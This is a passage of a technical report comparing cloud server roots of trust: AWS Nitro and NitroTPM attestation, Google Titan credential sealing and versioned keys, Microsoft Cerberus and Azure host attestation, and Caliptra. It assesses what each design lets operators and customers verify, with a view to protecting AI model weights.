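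The reviewers based these conclusions on interviews with senior Nitro engineers, internal documents and shared screens. They did no hands-on testing, so they did not, for example, alter a Controller's flash memory to see whether the server would refuse to boot. They also did not examine the implementation of individual components in depth, and the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and the cards' firmware and software were outside the scope. NCC Group therefore states that it cannot vouch that AWS built the system as designed.

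They also left out the physical environment, and either excluded attackers with physical access or deferred them to other work. AWS addresses that threat mainly by controlling access to its buildings. According to *Nitro System security in context*, staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor, and AWS logs and audits their access. These controls are less effective against authorised technicians than against strangers.

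AWS has presented the result more broadly than the report supports. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes the report's qualification that it found no gaps "as a matter of design", but three years later Wilson told a conference that the review had affirmed all of Nitro's security claims. The review is good evidence that AWS did not include in Nitro's design an administrative route for loading unapproved code, but it is weak evidence about bugs in the boot chain because the reviewers did not look for them.

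### What a customer can verify

AWS customers can check part of the system themselves. NitroTPM is a virtual device that behaves like a TPM inside a virtual machine. In September 2025, AWS added instance attestation, which uses NitroTPM to show that an instance started from a particular machine image, the file that contains its operating system and applications (AWS, 2025).

The customer first builds an image and calculates its reference measurements. When an instance starts from the image, NitroTPM records hashes in numbered registers, as a physical TPM does. The instance can then request an attestation document, which contains the register values and, optionally, a nonce. The Nitro Hypervisor signs the document. The customer's verifier checks the signature against a certificate that AWS publishes and compares the registers with the reference values.

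AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* names three registers for this comparison. Register 4 covers the boot program, which contains hashes of the code it may load next, so one measurement can represent the whole image. Register 12 covers the command line passed to the boot program, which an attacker could change without altering the program. Register 7 covers the policy that determines whose signatures the instance accepts.

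A customer who checks only register 7 can update an image without changing the expected value, as long as the same certificate signs both versions. However, the old image still passes the check, even if the update fixed a flaw in it. To block the old image, the customer has to issue a new certificate and rebuild the images.

Registers 0 and 1 would normally describe the earliest boot code, which AWS controls. AWS keeps both at constant values so that it can update this code without disturbing customers' checks. A customer therefore sees the same two values after any update, even if the new code is malicious. The documentation does not list a register for the hypervisor, the Controller or the main board's BIOS.

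| Part of the server | What checks it | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's firmware | The Controller's boot ROM and TPM | No measurement |
| Main board's BIOS and BMC firmware | The Controller, before release from reset | No measurement |
| Nitro Hypervisor | AWS's signature | A document signed by the hypervisor, but no hash of it |
| Instance's earliest boot code | AWS | Constant register values |
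| Instance's operating system and applications | NitroTPM and the customer's verifier | Measurements the customer can calculate in advance |

If malicious hypervisor code came through AWS's release pipeline with a valid signature, the instance above it would still start from the right image, and registers 4, 7 and 12 would hold the expected values. The hypervisor would sign an accurate attestation document, but it could also sign a false one, and the customer has no second source to check it against.

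A valid signature is still indirect evidence about the platform if only a correctly booted Nitro server can use the signing key, which would be the implicit attestation described in the last section. But AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, a guide for customers who write their own verifier, does not explain how the key depends on the Controller's checks. It lists the root certificate's lifetime as 30 years and tells customers to turn off revocation list checks, the usual way to learn that a certificate is no longer trustworthy. Customers can still reject expired certificates.

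Since May 2024, customers have also been able to retrieve the public half of a NitroTPM's permanent identity key, which helps them recognise a particular instance's NitroTPM (AWS, 2024). AWS again supplies this information through its own interface, so it adds no independent evidence about the hardware. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, has the same limitation in its analysis of enclaves, which are isolated compartments within an instance. It has to assume that the hypervisor behaves correctly and is not malicious.

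AWS's *Attestable AMIs* says that the measurements reflect the instance's initial boot state, so they also miss later changes made only in memory. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* is less exact and says that the feature can prove that only trusted software is running.

On its newest general-purpose servers, AWS offers stronger evidence about the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls how the rest of the hypervisor accesses virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved that this component prevents a virtual machine's data from being read or changed without authorisation. The proof, which Wilson puts at 330,000 lines, covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

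Independent inspection would let outsiders judge the code without relying on AWS's summary. A customer would still need to know that a given server runs the inspected version, and the attestation document includes no measurement that shows this. The component is also available only on instances with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and Saidi does not mention GPU or Trainium servers.

### GPU and Trainium servers

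AWS has said since at least 2024 that Nitro's protections extend to AI hardware. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that Amazon employees have no mechanism to access data that customers send to an accelerator. The statement covers AWS's own Inferentia and Trainium chips and GPU instances such as P4 and P5. Wilson repeated the general claim in June 2026 and named model weights among the things operators must not see.

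Attestation covers fewer machines than these statements do. A July 2026 copy of AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists Trn2, P5 and several P6 instances with Nvidia's Blackwell chips among the supported types. It omits P4, which the 2024 statement names, as well as Trn3 and P6e-GB300, which AWS announced in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A single Trn3 system can contain up to 144 accelerators, according to AWS. The list may lag behind the hardware, but a customer who relied on it could not plan to serve a model on attested Trn3 instances.

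The list also includes only virtual machines. A bare-metal tenant, who benefits most from the Security Chip, cannot use NitroTPM to confirm anything about the server, because the hypervisor signs the attestation document and a bare-metal instance runs without a hypervisor.

Even on a supported GPU instance, the document describes the customer's image, not the accelerators. The measurements cover the GPU driver, which is part of the image, but the format has no dedicated field for each GPU's firmware. It does have a field for up to 1,024 bytes of the customer's own data. If the GPUs can produce signed reports, a program in the measured image could collect them and put a hash of them all in that field. The verifier would then need the reports themselves, the GPU maker's certificates and a list of acceptable GPU firmware, none of which NitroTPM supplies.

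## Unlocking a server's credentials only after the right boot: Google Titan

Google encrypts the private key that a server uses to identify itself on the company's network. A security chip called Titan decrypts the key only if the server has booted the software Google chose for it. Without the key, the server can't exchange data with Google's other machines, so it receives no work. A Nitro server whose firmware has changed also goes out of service, but because it can't decrypt its own data.

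Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014. It had shipped devices with off-the-shelf security chips since 2009 but, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), could not fully assess their security because it had little or no access to their source code. Google last updated its main account of sealing in May 2024. Its newer *Titan hardware chip* (January 2025) gives more detail on how Google makes the chip and where it sits on the board.

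### Between the flash chip and the processor

Titan is a discrete root of trust, a low-power microcontroller with its own processor, memory and cryptographic circuits. It sits on the SPI bus between a boot flash chip and the component that boots from it. That component may be the BMC, the main processor or the chipset, which reads the boot flash on some Intel servers.

A TPM typically sits beside this path, so the main processor can start and run any code without involving it. The TPM can only withhold secrets afterwards. Titan sits in the path, so all the boot firmware has to pass through it. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains that Google also wired Titan into the board's power and reset circuits, so it can hold the board in reset or disable it at any time. On a Nitro server, the Controller and the Security Chip share these functions.

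McCune and Altherr tried Titan in front of an Intel chipset, a BMC and the microcontroller on a network card. In some designs, Titan checks only the BMC's firmware and the BMC then checks the main processor's, so the second check is only as reliable as the BMC's approved firmware.

Titan can check the whole flash chip without parsing everything on it, as long as Google knows what the contents should be. The check can therefore cover the settings that determine which drive the server boots from and the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a separate computer inside the chipset. Titan can also work alongside Intel's own boot protection. An attacker would then have to defeat both, and a dishonest insider at either company could undermine only one.

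The designers of SPI did not expect a chip in the middle of the bus, so Google runs the bus more slowly to give Titan time to filter the traffic. The first read of the firmware therefore takes longer, and a network card may have trouble starting before the server scans for PCIe devices. McCune and Altherr met those deadlines with little time to spare. To keep slow updates from delaying a restart, Titan can write and check a new firmware version while the old one stays in place, which takes roughly twice the flash space.

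For model weights, it matters whether the accelerators have the same protection. Google's 2025 document says Titan might be paired with a machine-learning accelerator, but it doesn't say which GPU or TPU servers have this pairing. Google says many machines have several separate roots of trust, and a later section covers how the company checks them together.

### Checking the chip, then the machine

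Titan has to check its own code before its verdict on anybody else's is worth much. McLellan (2018), in *Google's Titan*, a report on a conference talk by a Google engineer, gives the most detail on this part of the boot. Together with Google's own descriptions, it gives the following order:

1. Titan keeps the main processor in reset and tests its own logic and memory. If a test fails, Titan stays in reset too.
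2. Titan's boot ROM picks the newer of two stored copies of a small bootloader and checks its signature. If the check fails, it tries the other copy, and if that fails too, Titan freezes.
3. The bootloader does the same with two copies of Titan's main firmware. The identity of the firmware that passes goes into the calculation of Titan's keys.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware and blocks access to the flash chip until the check succeeds.
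5. Titan releases the main processor from reset.
6. The boot firmware loads further code. It can measure that code and send the measurements to Titan.

Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, because it knows what the server has run from the first instruction on. This includes microcode patches, the corrections that some processors load before running any boot firmware.

After boot, Titan also checks the signature on every update before it reaches the flash chip, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't simply write altered boot firmware there. Google says Titan can also refuse old, validly signed versions that the company has revoked, which addresses the rollback problem that AWS's account of its release process leaves open. Between bare-metal tenants, Google power-cycles the whole machine and confirms its measurements before handing it over. A technician who tampers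 with the SPI bus may still get past an external chip such as Titan, a weakness Google is addressing with Caliptra.

### Sealing a machine's credential

Every machine in Google's production fleet has a machine credential, made up of a public and private key pair and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. When two machines connect, each checks the other's certificate before they exchange any traffic. Google stores the credential sealed on the server's disk.

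A new sealed credential begins with a software update:

1. Google's automation starts the update and tells the credential service which software versions the server should run.
2. The credential service asks the server's Titan for a sealing key. Titan binds the key to a boot policy, meaning that it will use the key only if the server boots the intended software.
3. The credential service compares the policy on the key with the versions it received in the first step. If they match, it issues a machine credential.
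4. The credential service encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
5. The server stores the encrypted credential on disk, where Titan can decrypt it at later boots.

The comparison in step 3 protects against a key whose policy is too loose. If the policy accepted any kernel, a server running an altered kernel could unlock the credential. The credential service therefore checks the policy before it creates the credential.

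At the next boot, Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the kernel or hypervisor, and that layer measures the programs above it. Titan makes the credential available to the operating system only if the measurements satisfy the policy.

If an intruder has replaced the kernel, the altered kernel may still run, but the credential stays encrypted. The server then can't prove its identity, so other machines refuse its connections, and Google's scheduler gives it no jobs until automated repair restores the right software. It therefore couldn't fetch model weights from a storage service that requires a machine credential. Any weights already stored unencrypted on its drive would still be readable, because sealing protects only what Titan's keys have encrypted.

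This is a form of implicit attestation, so other machines do not need to check the measurements. A patch still requires a new credential for every machine, but Google's credential service issues it as part of the update.

The evidence is useful only if the intended software was chosen correctly. An administrator who could make the automation request a malicious kernel would get a credential sealed to that kernel, and every later check would pass. Titan can't detect a bad policy, so Google's requirement that several people approve sensitive actions has to prevent such requests.

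An unlocked credential also does not show that the server is still secure. Google's threat model includes a physical attacker who intercepts the decrypted credential between Titan and the processor, so the credential evidently leaves the chip in usable form. An intruder who takes over the operating system after a correct boot could use it, and perhaps copy it. Google says each server's credentials are bound to its own Titan chip. This makes a stolen sealed copy useless on another server, but it would not protect a copy taken from memory after decryption.

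Titan's audit logs may help investigators discover a theft of weights, but too late to stop it. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) describes how the chip signs log entries together with a counter that only goes up. An insider with full control of the server can't change or delete an entry without leaving a gap or an invalid signature.

### Recovering from a flawed kernel

Google's description of a security patch shows why Google must be able to revoke credentials as well as seal them. Suppose researchers find a flaw in kernel A and Google releases kernel B. Each server then gets a new credential that it can open only if it has booted kernel B.

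However, that server may still have its old credential, which it can unlock because Google sealed it to kernel A. Google therefore revokes the old credentials. Once other machines reject them, a server running kernel A can't receive jobs or user data until it installs kernel B. The same procedure works for a flaw in the boot firmware, because Titan measures that firmware before it runs.

### Keys that old Titan firmware cannot reach

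A flaw in Titan's own firmware is harder to handle because the chip enforces the boot policy. An attacker who controls the firmware could ignore the policy and decrypt the credential under any kernel. To address this, Google ties every sealed secret to a version number of Titan's firmware as well as to the server's boot policy.

Google signs each Titan firmware image together with its version number. When Titan starts, its bootloader checks the signature, reads the number and passes it to a hardware circuit that derives keys. Firmware version X can obtain keys for X and all lower versions, but not for higher ones. An attacker who changes the version number in an image from 7 to 8 to obtain the version 8 keys invalidates the signature.

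Google doesn't give the formula, but a chain of hashes is a simple way to get this property. Suppose a chip supports versions up to 10. The hardware derives key 10 from the chip's secret and then hashes downwards:

`key 9 = H(key 10)`

`key 8 = H(key 9)`

`key 7 = H(key 8)`

The hardware gives the running firmware only the key for its own version. Version 8 receives key 8 and can hash it once to get key 7, but version 7 would have to reverse the hash to get key 8, which nobody knows how to do.

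Now suppose that version 7 has a severe flaw. Google signs version 8 and installs it across the fleet. A patched server can still open its existing credential, since version 8 has access to key 7, so it keeps working. The credential service then issues a new credential bound to version 8 and revokes the old one. The two firmware versions can now open the following:

| What the server has stored | Flawed version 7 | Patched version 8 |
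|---|---|---|
| Data bound to version 6 | Opens | Opens |
| Old credential, bound to version 7 | Opens, but Google has revoked it | Opens, but Google has revoked it |
| New credential, bound to version 8 | Does not open | Opens |
| A later credential, bound to version 9 | Does not open | Does not open |

An intruder who reinstalls version 7 can exploit its flaw to ignore the boot policy and open everything in the first two rows. But the old credential no longer works on the network, and the new one stays encrypted. The intruder can't pretend to have installed the patch either, because Titan's attestation includes its firmware version. If the intruder blocks the update from the start, the server never gets a working credential and drops out of the fleet.

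The first two rows also show what the patch does not repair. Google says it seals sensitive data besides credentials. If that data included a key for decrypting model weights, bound to version 7, an attacker with the flawed firmware could still unseal the key. Sealing the same key again under version 8 would not help if the attacker had kept the earlier sealed file. The owner would have to encrypt the weights with a new key, and even that would not protect an encrypted copy the attacker had already taken.

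Versioned keys also depend on the code and hardware that enforce them. A flaw in Titan's boot ROM could let an attacker supply a false version number, and no later firmware could fix it. McLellan notes that Google therefore has to keep the boot ROM small and get it right before manufacture. Google also has no reason to issue version 8 until somebody discovers the flaw in version 7.

The version number is a security version number, which Google raises only when an image fixes a vulnerability. An update that only adds a feature can keep the same number and the same keys, whereas in basic DICE the keys would change. Google contributed to version 1.83 of the TPM specification, which lets other makers' TPMs tie keys to a security version in the same way. Google has deployed these features on its latest Titan chips.

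### Giving each chip an identity

This assumes that the credential service is communicating with a real Titan chip. A counterfeit could approve any boot and report any version number. Google therefore records every chip's identity at manufacture, in a locked room at the company that assembles and tests the chips. The process is fully automated, with nobody in the room.

An automated handler connects each new chip to another Titan chip, called a Scribe, which supervises the process. The new chip first uses a public key in its ROM to check the signature on the setup firmware it receives. It then generates a random secret and burns it into its fuses. All the chip's later keys derive from this secret, which the Scribe never receives. The new chip then creates a record containing a public key derived from the secret. The Scribe signs the record, and Google stores it in a registry.

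When a server with a Titan chip joins the production network, Google compares the chip's public key with the registry. A counterfeit chip's own key would not be in the registry, and a counterfeit that copied a genuine chip's public key would lack the matching private key.

Somebody who stole a Scribe could try to register counterfeits. To prevent this, the Scribe keeps its private signing key only in memory that loses its contents without power. After each restart, it must fetch an encrypted copy of the key from a Google service, and only that Scribe can decrypt it. Google registers each Scribe's key at an in-person ceremony that requires several people.

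McLellan also describes a protection against chips that leave the normal production route. Each chip moves through a series of states by blowing fuses, and it can't return to an earlier state. A chip that engineers have set up for laboratory work can never become a production chip, and a production chip sent back for fault analysis regains its test functions but loses its production ones. Titan also has sensors to detect attacks with lasers, heat or sudden changes in voltage. The Google engineer admitted that some of this was excessive for a building with armed guards.

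These measures make it hard to slip a false chip into Google's fleet, but they directly assure only Google, which designs the chip, keeps the registry, sets the boot policy and runs the service that checks it. In a post for the Trusted Computing Group, Google staff say that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's special features, through proprietary interfaces. A developer who rents a Google server to host its model therefore can't query the Titan chip directly to find out what the server booted. Google wants to move to standard TPM interfaces, mainly so it can buy servers with other companies' security chips.

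### OpenTitan

Google and several partners started OpenTitan in 2018 to build a root of trust whose hardware design and firmware anyone can inspect. lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, hosts the project, and Nuvoton manufactures the first production chip, Earl Grey.

Earl Grey boots much like Titan. Its ROM checks the first replaceable boot stage against keys belonging to the chip's creator, and that stage then checks firmware signed by the chip's owner. The difference that matters to a buyer is that ownership can pass to somebody else, who can then sign updates without asking the previous owner or the manufacturer.

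The published code shows how the chip resists fault injection. Most programs store "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, so flipping one bit can turn a failed check into a successful one. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenTitan instead uses the hexadecimal values 739 and 1d4. These differ in eight bits, so an attacker would have to flip exactly those eight to change one value into the other.

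Google's deployment of OpenTitan in its servers has been slower than the company expected. In February 2025, Google said Chromebooks with the chip would ship later that year and data centres would follow shortly after. The Chromebooks arrived in March 2026. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), data-centre deployment was then under way and "expected to land later this year". lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment* (2026) repeats the forecast.

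Later statements do not report that this has happened. In July 2026, lowRISC (2026) described Earl Grey as in mass production and shipping in Chromebooks, but did not mention any data-centre deployment. The last milestone on OpenTitan's own timeline is the Chromebook launch. MacDonald and colleagues, several of whom did the work while at Google, also name only Chromebooks as a product that ships with OpenTitan. Google's 2024 documents are easy to misread as evidence of data-centre use, because they list OpenTitan next to Titan chips among the open-source projects the company contributes to and uses. Unless Google says otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that a Google server in 2026 has a proprietary Titan chip.

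Earl Grey can check boot signatures with SLH-DSA, an algorithm meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Its successor, Earl Grey 2, will add faster quantum-resistant algorithms and hardware protection against memory errors. Work on Earl Grey 2 has already begun, and lowRISC expects design to continue into the first half of 2027.

Open code also lets outsiders look for flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches for vulnerabilities in OpenTitan, Caliptra and OpenPRoT, the open firmware project. Maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's main firmware and the rest across five other parts of the three projects. The count includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with another capability, such as physical access, and the researchers did not attack any real chips. Outsiders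 can't search Titan's proprietary code this way, so they have no comparable evidence about how many flaws it contains.

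## Filtering access to firmware flash: Microsoft's Project Cerberus

Microsoft announced Project Cerberus in 2017 as a root of trust for all the firmware in a server. Like Google's Titan, it is a microcontroller on the SPI bus, between a processor and the flash chip that holds the processor's firmware. Unlike Titan, it has a public specification and source code, so outsiders can follow its checks step by step. Microsoft also made the design independent of the processor's make, so that other companies could build it into their own servers.

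### A filter and its list of permitted firmware

A processor reads, writes or erases flash by sending commands over the SPI bus. Microsoft says that Cerberus intercepts these commands and strictly controls access to the flash before boot and while the server runs. A processor has to read its firmware and save its settings, but it rarely needs to overwrite its own boot code, so Cerberus can block commands that would do so.

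Cerberus takes its expectations from a signed file called the Platform Firmware Manifest. According to Weimer and Hamdy (2021), in *Project Cerberus*, a draft specification by two Microsoft engineers, the manifest contains:

- the name of each permitted firmware version, and where that name appears on the flash chip
- the expected hash of each part of the firmware, with the addresses it covers
- the regions that hold changeable data
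- the byte value that should fill all unused space

Titan checks whether Google has signed the firmware, whereas Cerberus compares the firmware with exact hashes listed in a manifest. Firmware with a valid manufacturer's signature still fails the check if its version is missing from the manifest. This helps prevent rollback. Suppose manifest 12 permits firmware 5.0 and 5.1, and researchers then find a flaw in 5.0. The operator moves its servers to 5.1 and installs manifest 13, which lists only that version. If an intruder puts 5.0 back on the flash chip, it fails the check. The intruder can't reinstall manifest 12 either, because manifest numbers can only go up.

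Changeable data is harder to protect because settings differ from server to server, so the manifest can't give a fixed hash for them. An attacker who can write to the flash regions that hold these settings could exploit any bug in how approved boot code reads them, and every hash would still match.

The manifest may sit on an external flash chip, because Cerberus may not have enough memory to hold all of it. That creates a time-of-check gap, since someone could change the manifest after Cerberus has checked its signature. Weimer and Hamdy address this by keeping a hash of the manifest's table of contents inside Cerberus. Whenever Cerberus needs an entry, it rereads the table, compares it with the stored hash, and then checks the entry against the entry's hash in the table. Entry hashes are optional, so this protects only the entries that have one.

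### From power-on to a running processor

With the strictest settings, a server with Cerberus starts as follows:

1. Cerberus starts its own firmware. It records each layer of that firmware, its boot keys and its rollback counters in a register that works like a TPM's.
2. It holds the processor in reset.
3. It finds the version name on the flash chip and looks up the matching manifest entry.
4. It hashes the parts of the firmware that the manifest marks for checking at every boot.
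5. If the hashes match, it releases the processor. If not, it keeps the processor from booting.

Other settings suit boards on which Cerberus can't hold the processor in reset. Cerberus can leave the processor running without access to flash and reset it after the check, or it can notify the processor that a check will take place at the next reset.

An ordinary boot includes fewer checks than a boot after an update:

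| Contents of the flash chip | After an update | At an ordinary boot |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware marked for every boot | Hashed | Hashed |
| Other firmware | Hashed | Skipped, because firmware that Cerberus has checked loads it |
| Unused space | Must be blank | Skipped |
| Changeable data | No fixed hash | No fixed hash |

The shorter check saves time and is reasonable if every write goes through the filter. A technician who removes the flash chip and rewrites it with separate equipment bypasses the filter, so Cerberus may treat the next start as an ordinary boot. The check would still detect a one-byte change to the first boot code. For the firmware that Cerberus skips, the server depends on the earlier boot code to check what it loads.

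### Updates and recovery

*Project Cerberus*, a short guide with the same title as the specification, describes flash divided into three areas. The active area holds the firmware in use, the staging area receives updates, and the recovery area holds a spare copy.

Before installing an authorised update, the operator needs a manifest that lists the new version. The new firmware goes into the staging area, where Cerberus looks up its version name and hashes every part of it. Cerberus then checks that the unused space is blank, which prevents an attacker from hiding extra code next to genuine firmware. It treats the copy as valid only if all these checks pass. If an update fails, the manifest determines whether Cerberus leaves the changeable data alone, restores it from a backup or erases it.

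If the active copy is damaged, Cerberus can use the recovery copy, which it checks in the same way. An operator who removes a flawed version from the manifest therefore has to replace the recovery copy too, or the server may have no valid firmware to recover from. Some boards also let Cerberus start a recovery when a watchdog, a timer that detects an unresponsive processor, runs out. This allows recovery from firmware that matches its hash but doesn't work on that board.

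### Settings that let a failed server start

Weimer and Hamdy describe two policies, one of which applies to each processor that a Cerberus chip protects. Under the active policy, Cerberus stops the processor from booting after a failed firmware check. Under the passive policy, it records the failure and lets the processor boot, so a passive server has measured boot rather than verified boot.

Cerberus also has a bypass mode, in which a board can run without full protection, though some configurations still block certain unwanted commands. A March 2020 change to Microsoft's public code, *Project Cerberus* (2020), lets a server boot in bypass mode if the firmware doesn't support its flash chip, with no way to activate protection afterwards. This keeps an incompatible board usable, but a technician could exploit it by swapping in an unsupported chip, unless a remote verifier detects that Cerberus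 never approved the firmware.

Physical access causes a second difficulty. Microsoft lists insiders with access to the hardware among the threats that Cerberus helps defend against. But the guide lists resistance to attacks on the board's wiring as an advantage that Boot Guard, the check built into Intel's processors, has over Cerberus. Cerberus is outside the processor, so an interposer between them could exploit the time-of-check gap. Boot Guard covers only the main processor's firmware, while Cerberus also covers the BMC's, so each can help make up for the other's weakness.

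### One chip challenges the others

The main board's Cerberus chip often can't reach the flash that holds the firmware of network cards, drives and accelerators. The Open Compute Project therefore gives each component its own root of trust, and the server a main one that checks the rest. In Cerberus, the main chip has two more signed files to check the components. One lists the components and how to reach them, and the other, the Component Firmware Manifest, lists acceptable measurements for each type of component.

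The main chip checks a component in this order:

1. It fetches and checks the component's certificate chain, much as an SPDM requester does.
2. It asks for the component's firmware version and selects the matching manifest entry.
3. It sends a challenge, and the component returns a signed register value that covers its own firmware.
4. It compares the value with the manifest. If the entry lists more registers, it requests those too.
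5. It records the result in its own log and registers.

The manifest can also set a rule instead of an exact value. For example, it can require a component's own firmware manifest to be number 13 or higher, so the operator can accept later manifests without listing each one.

According to Microsoft, every Cerberus chip has a unique identity with a certificate chain that leads to a Microsoft certificate authority. A counterfeit chip without such a certificate would fail in step 1, but an outsider must rely on Microsoft's assurance that a certified chip is genuine.

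The hierarchy lets an outside verifier learn about the whole server from the main chip, whose registers include the results of its checks on the other components. The verifier therefore relies on the main chip's firmware to have made those checks properly. The main chip challenges only the components on its list, so it would not challenge an extra device that somebody plugs in. It can stop a failed component from running only if the board has a power controller that can switch that component off.

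### Sending a secret to a server

Weimer and Hamdy also describe a form of sealing, in which a remote sender encrypts a secret for a server whose Cerberus registers have particular values. In one version, the sender chooses a random number, the seed, and encrypts it with the chip's public key. It then derives two keys from the seed:

`signing key = HMAC(seed, 0x00000001 || "signing key" || 0x00 || 0x00000100)`

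`encryption key = HMAC(seed, 0x00000001 || "encryption key" || 0x00 || 0x00000100)`

The sender encrypts the secret with the encryption key and lists the required value of each register. The sender then uses the signing key to protect both the encrypted secret and the list against changes. Cerberus decrypts the seed, derives the same keys, and checks that nobody has altered either one. If its registers match the list, Cerberus gives the server the encryption key.

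Cerberus returns that key unencrypted, and will return it again to anyone who submits the same package while the registers stay the same. The specification therefore requires a new key and a new secret each time. This method on its own would be a poor way to protect a key for model weights, because that key has to decrypt the same files repeatedly.

### How Azure admits or rejects a host

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, checks each server before running customers' work on it. Microsoft says that thousands of hosts are rebooted, reinstalled or repaired every day, and that each must pass this check before it can join the fleet. The Host Attestation Service verifies them from a locked-down environment in every Azure cluster.

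According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, the host sends the service the log of its last boot, backed by the registers in its TPM. The service compares the log with Microsoft's attestation policy. Among other things, it checks that verified boot is on, the lists of trusted and revoked signatures are correct, and debugging is off. It also checks the policy that controls which drivers may load after boot. Violations of that policy alert Microsoft's security staff, so this protection continues while the host runs.

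If a host's report passes Azure's check, Azure issues credentials that only that host can decrypt, and the host uses them to obtain further permissions. Google instead seals a credential in advance.

If a host fails attestation, the rest of Azure treats it as untrusted, which cuts off all communication to and from it. The failure also opens an incident. Staff investigate the cause and look for signs of compromise, and Microsoft repairs the host only after that analysis. The host can then try to rejoin the fleet. An altered host that fails attestation should never receive a customer's weights. If somebody tampers with a host already in use, the attestation service detects it only at the next attestation.

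Microsoft's accounts don't explain how Cerberus fits into this exchange. Its Cerberus page says the firmware manifest supplies a platform measurement to the Host Attestation Service, but its account of host attestation names the TPM as the root of trust and doesn't mention Cerberus. It is therefore unclear whether a host with a good TPM log could join the fleet if its Cerberus chip were missing, passive or in bypass mode.

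In *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, a 2022 post, Russinovich and Bryan Kelly explain that if the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker with physical access to the bus between it and the processor could falsify measurements or steal secrets. Microsoft, Google, Infineon and Intel developed Project Kirkland, a way to protect that bus through firmware updates alone. Russinovich and Kelly present it as a method for the industry to adopt and don't say that Azure's servers use it.

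### Which Azure servers have Cerberus

Azure uses Cerberus, and Russinovich gives one purpose for it, protecting the BMC's firmware. Microsoft's Cerberus page says more broadly that the chip's measurements can be used to check the host, the BMC and all peripherals, including network cards. But the page is describing what the design can do, and it doesn't name any server model, type of virtual machine or AI server.

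The public code doesn't show what Microsoft installed in its data centres either, because most of it is independent of the chip it runs on and developers add the parts for a particular device themselves. *Accelerating open source and hardware innovation to meet data and security demands*, from Microsoft, announced the code's release and anticipated products with Cerberus in 2020. None of these documents states whether Azure's GPU servers have Cerberus, whether it protects the accelerators' firmware, or whether Azure uses the active policy.

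Microsoft has made a broader commitment for a newer chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, a hardware security module that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them to the server's software. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware* says that the company will install it in every new server in its data centres. Taken literally, that includes new AI servers, though not those already in service. The chip's firmware is based on Cerberus, and one of its processors handles verified boot and attestation. However, the description concerns the protection of keys and doesn't mention filtering access to the main processor's boot flash, so the shared code is weak evidence that the new chip does the same job as Cerberus. Microsoft doesn't say whether the new chip replaces Cerberus or works alongside it.

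Two other designs move the root of trust into the component it protects. Hydra, which Microsoft developed with the chip maker Nuvoton, is a BMC with a built-in root of trust that can withhold access to debugging functions until the BMC has attested. Caliptra serves a similar purpose inside processors and accelerators, so it complements a chip on the board. Russinovich's post introduces both but gives no dates for their use in Azure and no plan for retiring Cerberus.

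## Building the root of trust into each chip: Caliptra

Titan and Cerberus are separate chips, so some of their communication with the processor crosses the circuit board, where a technician can attach an interposer. The interposer can pass genuine firmware through while the security chip checks it, then send altered firmware to the processor. It can also copy secrets, such as Google's machine credential, as they travel from the security chip to the processor, or falsify the measurements sent to a separate TPM.

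CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the Caliptra specification, acknowledges that a physical attacker with reasonable skill can use an SPI interposer to bypass a separate security chip, or external root of trust. Google acknowledges the same weakness of such chips in the document describing its own.

Caliptra moves the root of trust into the chip package, the casing around the silicon. It is a small block of circuitry, with its own processor, memory and firmware, that a chip maker can add to a main processor, a GPU, a network card or a drive controller.

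### What an interposer can still do

An interposer on the flash wires can still send altered firmware to an accelerator that contains Caliptra. But the accelerator hashes the code it receives, and the hash reaches Caliptra without leaving the chip. As long as the accelerator runs the same copy it hashed, the altered firmware either fails its signature check or produces a measurement that differs from the expected one. Caliptra's private keys also stay inside the package.

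The interposer can still corrupt the firmware so that the accelerator never starts. CHIPS Alliance says a physical attacker can trivially defeat updates and recovery no matter where a designer puts those functions. A server that fails to start inconveniences its owner but does not expose any weights.

Data that leaves the chip package is a bigger concern for a model's owner. Caliptra handles identity and firmware, and the specification does not require it to encrypt data at the speed of memory or PCIe. Weights moving from host memory to an accelerator therefore need separate protection. Google says it treats every connector, cable and circuit-board trace as untrusted, and it uses memory encryption for confidential workloads.

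Each Caliptra block covers only its own package, so a server with eight accelerators would need eight blocks. Google's design keeps Titan in front of the boot flash and adds Caliptra inside the chips.

### An open design shared by competitors

Chip makers used to build their own roots of trust, with inconsistent security properties, and server designers compensated by adding security chips to the motherboard, according to the Open Compute Project's *Cloud Security Integrating Trust Into Every Chip*. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) says that Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established Caliptra in 2022 to make roots of trust consistent and open to inspection.

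The project publishes the firmware and the code that describes the circuits, and anyone can propose changes. According to 2025 slides from CHIPS Alliance, the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote and control the use of the Caliptra trademark. The firmware is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Bryankel puts the complete design at about 1.64 million logic gates, 62% of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys.

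Caliptra 1.0, from February 2024, provided identity, measurement and attestation. Version 2.0, from April 2025, added a mode in which Caliptra controls which firmware may run. Microsoft introduced version 2.1 in October 2025. Among other additions, it manages encryption keys for self-encrypting drives, which could help protect model weights in storage.

### Passive mode: the chip reports to Caliptra

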